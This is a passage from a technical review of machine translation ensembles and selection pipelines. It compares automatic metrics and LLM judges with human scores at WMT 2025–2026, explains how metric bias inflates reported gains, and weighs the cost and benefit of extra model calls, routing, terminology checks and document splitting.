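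These figures look far better than the τ of 22 in Amsterdam, but the tasks differ. A selector has to tell apart good translations of the same sentence. Merx and colleagues measured agreement across many different sentences, so a judge got credit for noticing that one sentence was translated worse than another. Their translators also included a small model that sometimes wrote in the wrong language, which is easy to score. Gemini agreed less with the speakers on whether a translation suited its audience, with correlations from 0.82 for French to 0.54 for Khmer.

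Judges miss even gross failures in some languages. In the 2025 competition, some systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, wrote Serbian in the wrong script or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer could flag translations that an annotator had given less than 10 out of 100, again using F1, here as a percentage:

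| | Second annotator | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | CometKiwi | GEMBA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 86 | 73 | 74 | 55 | 29 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 61 | 39 | 58 | 25 |

Each scorer's cut-off was set after seeing the human scores, so all the automatic figures are optimistic. GEMBA-v2 was among the best judges of single texts overall but one of the worst here. A pipeline should therefore run a language check before it uses any judge, like the check that removed Russian texts from Kanojia and colleagues' selections. Where a human translation exists, the review of low-resource judges also recommends using chrF alongside the judge, because a text in the wrong variety of the language shares little of the human translation's spelling.

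## Do the gains survive human evaluation?

Most studies that found a gain from selecting or merging translations measured it with automatic scores. A scorer that often fails to identify the better of two translations can overstate a pipeline's quality, especially when the pipeline used that scorer to choose its output. Human annotators have now scored enough competition entries to show how large the error can be.

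### How a metric's mistakes add up

Metric bias builds up in steps:

1. Every metric overrates some translations. MetricX, for example, gave fluent Russian a better score than correct Kazakh.
2. A selector returns the candidate with the highest score, which is often one that is both good and overrated.
3. If the metric also supplies the reward in training, the model learns to write whatever the metric overrates, along with what it scores correctly.
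4. Researchers then score the result with the same metric or a related one, and the overrating counts as improvement.

Suppose the true quality of several drafts has a standard deviation of 6 points, and the metric adds random errors with a standard deviation of 8. The metric's scores then have a standard deviation of 10, because 6² + 8² = 10², and their correlation with quality is 0.6. Only part of any gain on the metric is real:

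real gain = gain on the metric × (variance of quality / variance of metric scores) = gain on the metric × 0.36

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five drafts scores 1.16 standard deviations above average, and the best of 50 scores 2.25 above. These are the gains over an average draft:

| Scored with | Best of 5 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The metric that chose the draft | 11.6 | 22.5 |
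| A related metric, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first one's | 7.9 | 15.3 |
| Many human annotators | 4.2 | 8.1 |

Switching to a related metric removes only half of the exaggeration. In this example, a larger pool still brings some real improvement. Actual metrics can do worse because they occasionally make huge errors, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. This may explain why human evaluators preferred the plain baseline in the 2022 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, where COMET-QE chose among up to 200 drafts.

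A correlation of 0.6 is also optimistic. Kanojia and colleagues ran three QE metrics on 25,824 translations that annotators had scored in 2025. Within each language pair, the correlations with human scores were between 0.17 and 0.55. For pairs of translations of the same text, the metrics gave the higher score to the one annotators preferred 56 to 58 per cent of the time.

The 2026 human scores show how this affected their pipeline, which relied mainly on MetricX. These figures are for the four models that supplied most of the pipeline's choices. Lower MetricX scores are better.

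| Model | MetricX, all its translations | MetricX, those selected | Human score, those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 4.98 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 5.12 | 79.0 |
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 3.29 | 54.1 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 2.60 | 52.8 |

Annotators rated the translations with the best predicted scores the worst. The low predicted error for the last two models comes partly from the mix of texts, since the selector chose open models mostly for spoken texts, where MetricX generally predicts few errors. But the predicted scores averaged over all translations don't separate good models from bad ones either. Their rank correlation with the human scores across the seven models was 0.07.

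An untrained metric can have the same bias if the reference comes from one of the systems it scores. GPT-5.5 wrote 23 per cent of the translations that Kanojia and colleagues offered as substitutes for human references. When they scored the competition entries against these translations with chrF, GPT-5.5 came first, but the annotators ranked it eighth.

The metrics that developers optimise most also did poorly in the 2026 competition for automatic scorers. *Hy-MT3* lists the results for eight translation directions. Agreement on systems is the share of system pairs in which the scorer and the annotators give the higher score to the same system, with partial credit for uncertain cases. Agreement on single texts is the correlation between the scorer's and the annotators' score differences for two translations of the same text.

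| | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET (2022) | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.724 | 0.426 |

Many teams select or train with CometKiwi and xCOMET, while few would train a system to match the spelling of a reference, so metric bias probably explains some of this order. Bias can't explain all of it, because chrF and COMET use a reference translation and CometKiwi doesn't.

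### Tencent's entry in 2025

The clearest public case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model that Tencent entered in the 2025 competition. Kocmi and colleagues report that it came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but that human annotators scored it considerably lower than the top systems. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a single model, which won in 14 language pairs.

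The exception was English to Bhojpuri, where Tencent's model came 21st of 35. The organisers ranked systems there by chrF++ alone, because nobody had established whether the other metrics work for Bhojpuri.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* explains how the organisers made the automatic ranking. For most pairs they used five scorers: three trained metrics (CometKiwi, MetricX and xCOMET) and two language models as judges (Command A and GPT-4.1). They put the five on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights, and stretched the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. The trained metrics therefore made up three-fifths of the score. These are the two systems' results on two language pairs:

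| | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET | Command A | GPT-4.1 | Automatic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to Czech** | | | | | | |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 5.5 | 0.639 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 6.2 | 0.574 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 3.4 |
| **English to Egyptian Arabic** | | | | | | |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 5.7 | 0.388 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 7.6 | 0.267 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 5.6 |

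For both language pairs, Tencent's model had the best score on all three trained metrics, with one tie. Both language-model judges ranked it third for Czech and seventh for Arabic, so there was reason to doubt the metric scores before any human had scored a sentence.

Laniqo, a nine-billion-parameter system, showed the same pattern as Tencent's model. For Czech, it had the second-best xCOMET score, but GPT-4.1 scored it below at least 29 other systems. This gap suggests that its builders used xCOMET or a similar metric for selection or training. Language-model judges have the same weakness, since the organisers note that some teams used the judging prompt as a training reward.

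It would be easy to read Tencent's result as a failure of merging, but the system changed several things at once. In Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the abstract describes two phases of training:

1. Several leading language models translated the training texts. The team used their translations as substitutes for human references and fine-tuned Hunyuan-7B on them.
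2. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that combined several measures.

In the first phase the other models only supply training data, and the finished model runs without them. The abstract also mentions "fusion via reinforcement learning", which may mean the model learned to merge drafts, as Tencent's Chimera did. It isn't clear from the abstract whether the entry merged drafts when translating the competition texts.

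The abstract also omits the measures used in the reward. Tencent's technical report on the related Hunyuan-MT models lists xCOMET and a rating from DeepSeek-V3 among the rewards, and CometKiwi among the filters for training data. If the competition entry was trained the same way, two of the five scorers in the automatic ranking had already influenced its training. That could produce a large gap between automatic and human scores even without merging.

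Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best entry in the constrained track, which limits systems to 20 billion parameters, public training data and open weights. For 10 language pairs, it was in the track's winning group, the systems whose annotator scores were not reliably lower than the best system's. Learning from several larger models may well have helped a small model, though by less than the automatic ranking suggested.

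Gemini won as a single model, but it was also the most expensive model the organisers tested, because they set no limit on its reasoning and its output rose 6.6-fold as a result.

### The ensembles of 2026

The 2026 competition is a better test of multi-model pipelines because several teams entered one. The organisers subtitled their findings paper "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Contrastive" refers to side-by-side scoring and "dynamic" to the sampling. WMT announced beforehand that annotators would see the weaker systems less and less often, leaving more scores to separate the strong ones.

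Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a listing of the conference papers, includes three entries that describe themselves as combining models or translations:

- **Wayfinder** is an "agentic ensemble-and-postcheck system", which combines several outputs and then checks the result.
- **TRIVE** is a "tri-fusion verified translation agent", which presumably merges three sources and verifies the merged text.
- **Relay-MT**, from Samsung's research centre in Poland, is a "multi-agent" ensemble of language models.

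None of the titles include the names of the models used. The two other pipelines with known human scores are the one by Kanojia and colleagues and UvA-MT, the Amsterdam entry, which selects among drafts by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4.

Kanojia and colleagues recalculated human scores from the organisers' published annotations, which cover 48 systems and contain 102,060 scored items. Annotators scored different systems on different texts, so they compared each rival with their own entry on the same segments only. They did this separately for the texts on which their selector had kept a draft from GPT-5.5 or Gemini and for those on which it had kept one from an open model. Combining the two groups gives approximate scores out of 100 for 16 language pairs:

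| System | Type | All texts | Spoken | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One model | 82.7 | 78.7 | 83.7 |
| TRIVE | Ensemble | 82.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Wayfinder | Ensemble | 82.6 | 77.5 | 83.9 |
| Lumen | One model, with a final check | 82.4 | 76.4 | 84.0 |
| UvA-MT | Selection, two models | 80.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | One model | 80.2 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Kanojia and colleagues' entry | Selection, seven models | 75.9 | 63.1 | 79.1 |

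The first four systems are tied. The margin of error here is about half a point, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two ensembles differ by a tenth of a point. Kanojia and colleagues' paper also splits the same texts a second way, which gives almost the same averages, 82.4 for Gemini and TRIVE and 82.5 for Wayfinder. These figures may not match the official ranking, because the organisers' release doesn't state how they average the scores.

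The best ensembles of 2026 did very well but didn't beat one strong model by an amount a reader would notice. They may still have improved a lot on their own component models if those were all weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but if Gemini was one of the components, adding the others gained them nothing noticeable.

Annotators scored the pipeline by Kanojia and colleagues almost seven points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, which was one of the models in its pool. The team roughly estimated that a selector that never kept an open model's draft would score 81.3, still 1.4 points below Gemini alone.

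The scores don't show whether voting helped UvA-MT. The system used 16 drafts and 142 calls to the judge, and scored two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro and about level with GPT-5.5. The comparison doesn't include either of the models that wrote its drafts. Both may be weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, in which case voting could have improved on them and still produced this score.

Relay-MT isn't among the six systems that Kanojia and colleagues treat as the strongest, so it probably scored lower than the other two ensembles. The gap between its score and those of the models it combines is unknown.

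For anyone considering paying for an ensemble, the most informative comparison in the table is between Wayfinder and Lumen. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a single 14-billion-parameter model trained partly by distillation, meaning on a stronger model's behaviour. Like Wayfinder, Lumen ends with a "postcheck" stage, and the two papers share two authors. Wayfinder, the ensemble, finished 0.2 points ahead of Lumen, well within the margin of error.

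An ensemble with a good final check could outscore its components even if its merging step improved no sentences. Every text in 2026 came with instructions, such as a glossary to follow or a file format to preserve, and the organisers counted a failure to follow them as an error. Even with its check, Lumen passed its developers' automatic test of instruction-following for only 83.4 per cent of texts, compared with 92.0 per cent for translation quality.

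### What an automatic judge made of the same systems

Before the human scores came out, Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ranked the 2026 systems with GPT-4.1 mini. The model read each translation three times. It looked for accuracy errors with the source in view, for fluency errors in the translation alone, and for names and terms that changed within a document. It graded each error from 1 to 4, and the total counted against the system. Kim and colleagues ranked the systems within each of 21 language pairs and averaged the ranks:

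| System | FACET's average rank | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Wayfinder | 4.5 | 82.6 |
| Lumen | 4.5 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6 | 80.2 |
| UvA-MT | 5.0 | 80.7 |
| TRIVE | 5.4 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.5 | 82.7 |

Three pipelines beat Gemini 3.1 Pro easily on FACET, but human evaluators scored two of them level with it and the third two points lower. Although FACET also covered more language pairs, that is unlikely to explain a drop from a tie for first place to an average rank of 10.5.

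FACET similarly misranked the human translators' work. It gave translations that people had written from scratch an average rank of 13.3, but those translations came first in Kanojia and colleagues' recalculation. It gave machine translations that people had corrected the best average rank, 1.3. Before they had human scores, Kim and colleagues suggested that the judge either recognises polished work or favours text that follows the structure of the source and penalises the freer choices of people translating from scratch. The human scores support the second explanation.

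Gemini 3.1 Pro may have lost places for the same reason, though nobody has checked how freely it translates. GPT-4.1 mini may also favour the style of other GPT models, which would help GPT-5.5. This is a second way for an automatic score to show a gain that annotators don't see. It isn't metric bias in the strict sense, because nothing suggests that any team tuned its entry on FACET.

### A design that would isolate merging

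Competition entries differ in their models, prompts, training and final checks, so you can't tell from an entry's rank what the merging step contributed. To isolate that contribution, people would have to score several versions of the same system in the same round.

For a pipeline that merges finished drafts, the team would enter each component model alone, with the same prompt and final check as the full system. Any advantage of the full pipeline over the strongest single model comes from the other drafts and the merging call. Comparing that model's output with and without a revision of its own draft would show how much of the advantage came from a second pass alone.

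For a model trained like Tencent's, the test needs four versions of the same small model:

| | Trained on one strong model's translations | Trained on several models' translations |
|---|---|---|
| No metric in the reward | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Metric in the reward | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing the human scores of versions 1 and 2 shows what the extra models add. Comparing version 1 with version 3, and version 2 with version 4, shows what the reward adds. If the automatic score rises much more than the human score between versions 1 and 3, the excess is metric bias that merging did not cause. If the excess is larger between versions 2 and 4, training on several models' translations has made the bias worse. If the finished model will also merge drafts when it is used, the team would have to test each version with and without that step.

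Annotators could score all these versions side by side, as they already do in the competition, but the organisers limit how many entries are scored. Kanojia and colleagues submitted seven versions in 2026, including the best single open system and the best single closed one, and the annotators scored only the main version.

The effect is also hard to measure because it is small. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two ensembles are a tenth of a point apart, but about 7,600 segments gave a margin of error of half a point. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a point would take 25 times as many segments, or about 190,000, nearly twice the number of scored items in the whole 2026 release.

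## Which texts repay the extra computation?

The best ensembles of 2026 tied on average with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a single model. Several drafts may still help a lot on some texts, and a pipeline that made extra calls only for those texts would need much less computation.

### What each method costs

A single translation takes one model call, revising it takes two, and three models with a merging model take four. The Amsterdam entry takes 158 calls, 16 for drafts and 142 for judging. For *N* drafts from each of two models, Wu and colleagues need

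judge calls = 2N(N − 1) + 4N − 2

The first term counts the judge calls that compare each pair of drafts by the same model, in both orders. The rest counts the calls that compare each model's winner with the other model's drafts, minus two that would repeat the comparison between the winners. A full tournament among all 16 drafts would take 240 calls. Halving the drafts to four per model would cut the calls from 142 to 38.

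Calls also differ in length. The estimates below are for a text of 100 words and assume:

- The source and each translation have 150 tokens.
- Instructions add about 75 tokens to a translation request and 150 to a judging or merging request.
- Each revision request repeats the source, as the Amsterdam prompt does.
- The merging model writes 300 tokens of comments before its translation, and no model does any other reasoning.
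- Every model charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. These are round illustrative prices, not any provider's list.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost of 1,000 texts | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 1 | 225 | 150 | $2 | 1 |
| Draft and one revision | 2 | 795 | 300 | $5 | 2.4 |
| Three drafts, merged | 4 | 1,425 | 900 | $12 | 6 |
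| Amsterdam method, four drafts per model | 46 | 26,670 | 1,580 | $69 | 35 |
| Amsterdam method, eight drafts per model | 158 | 93,630 | 3,820 | $225 | 116 |
| Same 16 drafts, full tournament | 256 | 152,430 | 4,800 | $353 | 181 |

Judging accounts for about 82 per cent of the Amsterdam entry's estimated cost of $225 for 100,000 words. A judge at a fifth of the price would reduce the total to $78, still 40 times the cost of one translation. A publisher could easily afford the full $225 for an important book, since it is less than a quarter of a cent per word. For millions of product pages, the method would need to bring a clear improvement to justify its cost.

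### Which sentences gain from more drafts

Some sentences have much more to gain than others. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, had four small models write 1,024 drafts of each sentence in a 960-sentence test set, from English into Spanish, Russian and German. They chose among random subsets of the drafts, by MBR decoding with COMET or by QE reranking with CometKiwi, and scored the choices with COMET. If Q(n) is a sentence's average score when the selector has *n* drafts, then

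total gain = Q(1,024) − Q(1)

saturation point = the smallest *n* at which the sentence has achieved 95 per cent of its total gain

A sentence that scores 80 with one draft and 84 with 1,024 has a total gain of 4 and reaches saturation at 83.8. With a translation model of two billion parameters, about 60 per cent of sentences had reached saturation by 128 drafts. The rest were still improving, but not necessarily by much, since a sentence can take hundreds of drafts to improve by a fraction of a point.

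The best early predictor of a large total gain was the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens while writing a first translation. Uncertainty correlated with the gain at 0.57 to 0.69 under MBR and 0.35 to 0.43 under QE reranking. It was a poor predictor of how many drafts a sentence needed, with correlations of at most 0.23. Under MBR, sentence length predicted this somewhat better (0.26 to 0.37), and longer sentences tended to need more drafts.

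Under MBR, sentences whose initial drafts differed most in meaning generally gained most from a larger pool of drafts. MBR compares the drafts anyway, so measuring this variety takes no extra computation. Researchers tested this signal by giving every sentence eight drafts and expanding the pool to 256 for only some sentences. Choosing those with the most varied drafts raised the average score more than choosing at random, but less than knowing in advance which sentences would gain most.

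This suggests that a pipeline could write a few drafts and continue only if they disagree. This rule misses errors that all the drafts share. The evidence is limited to automatic scores, and COMET both chose and scored the MBR translations. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues did not test whether the rule beats giving every sentence the same number of drafts with the same total computation.

### Stopping early

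Chen and colleagues decide when to stop by watching the selector's best score. Their method, QUIT, works like this:

1. Generate eight drafts and record the best score so far.
2. Repeat until there are eight such records, which takes 64 drafts.
3. If the highest and lowest of the eight records differ by no more than 0.001, stop and return the best draft.
4. Otherwise start a new set of eight records, up to a limit of 512 drafts.

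They also tested a version that checks sooner, after four records, and one that accepts larger changes in the score. The results are averages over three translation models and two years of test sets. GEMBA is a language-model judge's score, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Selector | Drafts, on average | Speed-up | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF++ | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR, no early stopping | 512 | 1.0 | 5.63 | 41.4 | −6.98 |
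| MBR, eight records | 252 | 2.3 | 5.67 | 41.4 | −7.02 |
| MBR, four records | 133 | 4.4 | 5.72 | 41.3 | −7.11 |
| MBR, four records, larger changes allowed | 45 | 12.2 | 5.81 | 41.2 | −7.28 |
| QE, no early stopping | 512 | 1.0 | 5.50 | 39.7 | −7.22 |
| QE, eight records | 133 | 3.7 | 5.62 | 40.3 | −7.16 |
| QE, four records | 59 | 8.4 | 5.72 | 40.5 | −7.23 |

With eight records, QUIT cut the number of drafts by about half under MBR and three-quarters under QE reranking. MetricX scores worsened by 0.04 and 0.12 points respectively, at most about an eighth of a minor error per text. With 45 drafts instead of 512, the loss under MBR was only 0.18 points. With eight records, the average time for MBR fell from 55 to 25 seconds per segment. Two older methods that speed up only the comparisons between drafts saved at most 5 per cent of the time, because writing the drafts takes nearly all of it.

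QE reranking stops sooner because its best score changes only when a better draft appears, while every new draft changes all the MBR scores. The extra drafts may not have helped QE reranking. With all 512 drafts, chrF++ was lower than with 59 and the judge's score was almost the same, perhaps because CometKiwi picked more drafts that it scores too highly.

Most commercial pipelines make far fewer drafts than this. Even the version of QUIT that stops earliest makes at least 16 drafts, as many as the Amsterdam entry makes in total. A team with such a small pool would need to check after every draft or two whether to stop, and Chen and colleagues did not test checks that frequent.

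### Calling only some of the models

A pipeline can also save model calls by choosing its models before any of them translates. *Faster Machine Translation Ensembling with Reinforcement Learning and Competitive Correction* (Prasad, Zaki and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, SmartGen, built mainly for English and Hindi. A small network reads the source sentence and picks three of eight translation systems, and a fusing model combines their translations. The network learns which systems to pick by using the BLEU score of the fused translation as feedback. On 100 test sentences, translation was 2.3 times faster than with all eight systems.

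Careful choice matters because one poor candidate can make the merged text much worse. The researchers' fusing model scored 85.8 BLEU when they gave it three copies of the human translation, but only 68.4 when they gave it one copy alongside the best machine translations.

SmartGen scored about the same as LLM-Blender, which needs all eight translations. But one of the eight systems, IndicTrans2, a translation model built for Indian languages, usually did better alone:

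| BLEU | IndicTrans2 alone | SmartGen |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi to English, average of four public tests | 47.0 | 44.4 |
| English to Hindi, average of four public tests | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Hindi to English, private entertainment texts | 60.6 | 58.3 |
| English to Hindi, private entertainment texts | 42.0 | 48.1 |

IndicTrans2 scored higher than SmartGen on seven of the eight public tests, with one call instead of four. SmartGen's one large win was on the company's own entertainment texts. Prasad and colleagues had trained their system on similar private data, so the win may come from that training more than from combining models. A second version, in which a language model first improves the weaker candidates, won on the entertainment texts in both translation directions but lost to IndicTrans2 on the same seven public tests.

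### Sending only hard sentences to a language model

Routing sends each sentence to one model, so there are no translations to merge. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Combining the Best of Both Worlds*, used it at Huawei to limit calls to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. A conventional translation model, which needs less computation, handles most sentences. A small classifier sends a sentence to Llama only if it predicts from the source text that the conventional model will translate it badly and Llama will do clearly better.

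To train the classifier, they translated a million sentences with both models and scored the results with COMET. The positive examples were 10,000 sentences that the conventional model had translated badly and on which Llama had the largest lead. These are COMET scores for Chinese to English:

| Text type | Conventional model | Llama alone | With routing | Sentences sent to Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
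| News | 79.0 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 29% |
| General (Flores) | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 1% |
| Literary | 59.7 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 80% |
| Technical | 83.4 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 7% |
| Average | 77.3 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 30% |

Routing beat the better single model by a point on average while sending Llama less than a third of the sentences. For English to Chinese, it gained 0.6 points while sending Llama 23 per cent. The classifier could distinguish text types quite well, but a team that already knows the text type could do better without it. For Chinese to English, using Llama for all literary and news texts and the conventional model for the rest would have averaged 79.3. For English to Chinese, using Llama only for literary texts would have averaged 84.2, against 83.6 for the classifier. These rules were chosen with the results already known, but a company could find its own by testing both models on a sample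 of each text type.

Routing by QE score did worse. This method translates with the conventional model first and sends the sentence to Llama if CometKiwi gives the result a low score, without checking whether Llama will do better. On English-to-Chinese technical texts, it sent Llama 53 per cent of the sentences and the score fell from 86.3 to 80.6.

The Huawei team had trained the conventional model partly on the company's technical texts, and Llama 3.1 8B is small by current standards. A stronger language model might beat the conventional model on all four text types. The team also used COMET both to train the classifier and to score the results. Measured with BLEURT instead, the gain was about 1.5 points for Chinese to English but only 0.2 for English to Chinese.

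### Specialised terms

Technical and financial texts often come with a list of required translations. *IRB-MT at WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Grubišić and Korenčić, 2025) describes a system that combined selection and merging for such texts. Seven versions of small open models each translated the text, and three models each read all seven translations and wrote a new one. A program then chose among the ten results by combining MetricX with a count of the required terms used correctly. Each text took ten model calls plus the scoring.

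The test texts averaged about ten words each and came from information technology. "Merged" in the table means the best of the three models that read all seven translations, and "Selected" is the system's final choice from all ten.

| From English into | MetricX, no term list: best translator | Merged | Selected | Terms correct, with list: best translator | Merged | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
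| German | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 78% | 74% | 86% |
| Spanish | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.24 | 85% | 85% | 88% |
| Russian | 1.42 | 1.53 | 0.77 | 89% | 88% | 94% |

Merging did no better than the best single translator, and selection produced almost all of the gain. The MetricX gains are doubtful because MetricX was used in choosing the translations. The gains in correct terms are more credible, since a program can check fairly reliably whether a required term appears. In the official evaluation, which used other measures, the system placed fourth of 20 for term accuracy and sixth for chrF++.

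A design that uses fewer model calls would have one good model translate with the term list in its prompt, check the terms with a program, and call another model only if a term is missing. In these tests the best translator already got 78 to 89 per cent of the terms right, so most texts would need one call. Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, found that proper term lists consistently improved overall quality and term accuracy, and that systems score close to the maximum on single sentences but still fall short on long financial documents.

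### Long documents

Long documents make it harder to keep terms consistent. The financial documents in that competition averaged about 43 paragraphs. Grubišić and Korenčić ran their whole pipeline on each paragraph separately, with nine candidates for each. On average, no candidate supplied more than about 16 per cent of the chosen paragraphs. If each choice was independent of the last, neighbouring paragraphs came from the same candidate only about one time in eight.

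The term lists for these documents often allowed several translations of a term, and each model was prompted to choose the one that best fitted the paragraph. In a German contract, "lessee" could then become *Mieter* in one paragraph and *Leasingnehmer* in the next. Both are acceptable, but a reader might think they refer to different parties. Counting accepted terms doesn't measure this inconsistency. The competition also scored consistency, but Grubišić and Korenčić report only chrF++ and term accuracy for their system.

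Splitting also led to a programming error. To find which terms occurred in each paragraph, the code looked for terms with spaces around them, but Chinese text often has no spaces between words. Official term accuracy was 96.6 per cent from English into Chinese but 62.4 per cent from Chinese into English. The Chinese-to-English figure rose to 96.6 per cent when the team corrected the error.

Splitting a document still has advantages. According to *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of translation with context, language models often leave out sentences when they translate a whole document, while translating sentence by sentence harms consistency and fluency. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Doc2FRC* that whole-document translations also tend to repeat phrases and get worse as they go on. They trained seven-billion-parameter models on pieces within a fixed range of lengths, which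 did substantially better than models trained on whole documents.

For stronger models, splitting can cost more than it saves. Tan and colleagues translated literary texts in units of different sizes, with whole documents cut only above about 2,000 words. A judge model scored the results out of 100:

| | Sentence by sentence | Paragraph by paragraph | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 90.0 |
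| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 76.4 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.3 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

GPT-5.2 lost 5.3 points when it worked one paragraph at a time, about twice its largest gain from revising a whole-document draft. A pipeline that drafts and merges by paragraph therefore starts with a much lower score than a single call to a strong model. Suzuki and colleagues avoided this by translating and merging whole dialogues. None of these studies compared merging whole documents with merging by paragraph, so how much merging by paragraph harms consistency remains unmeasured.

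A compromise is to rewrite a small piece at a time with the whole document in the prompt, as Tan and colleagues did for revision. But the model then has to process the whole document again for every piece. At the prices assumed above, revising a 2,000-word text costs about 4 cents in one call and about 72 cents sentence by sentence. The extra spending didn't help GPT-5.2, which after two rounds had gained 2.3 points by sentence and 2.6 by whole document. DeepSeek-V3 gained 4.0 points by sentence and 1.7 by whole document, so a team should test its own model before paying for the smaller pieces.
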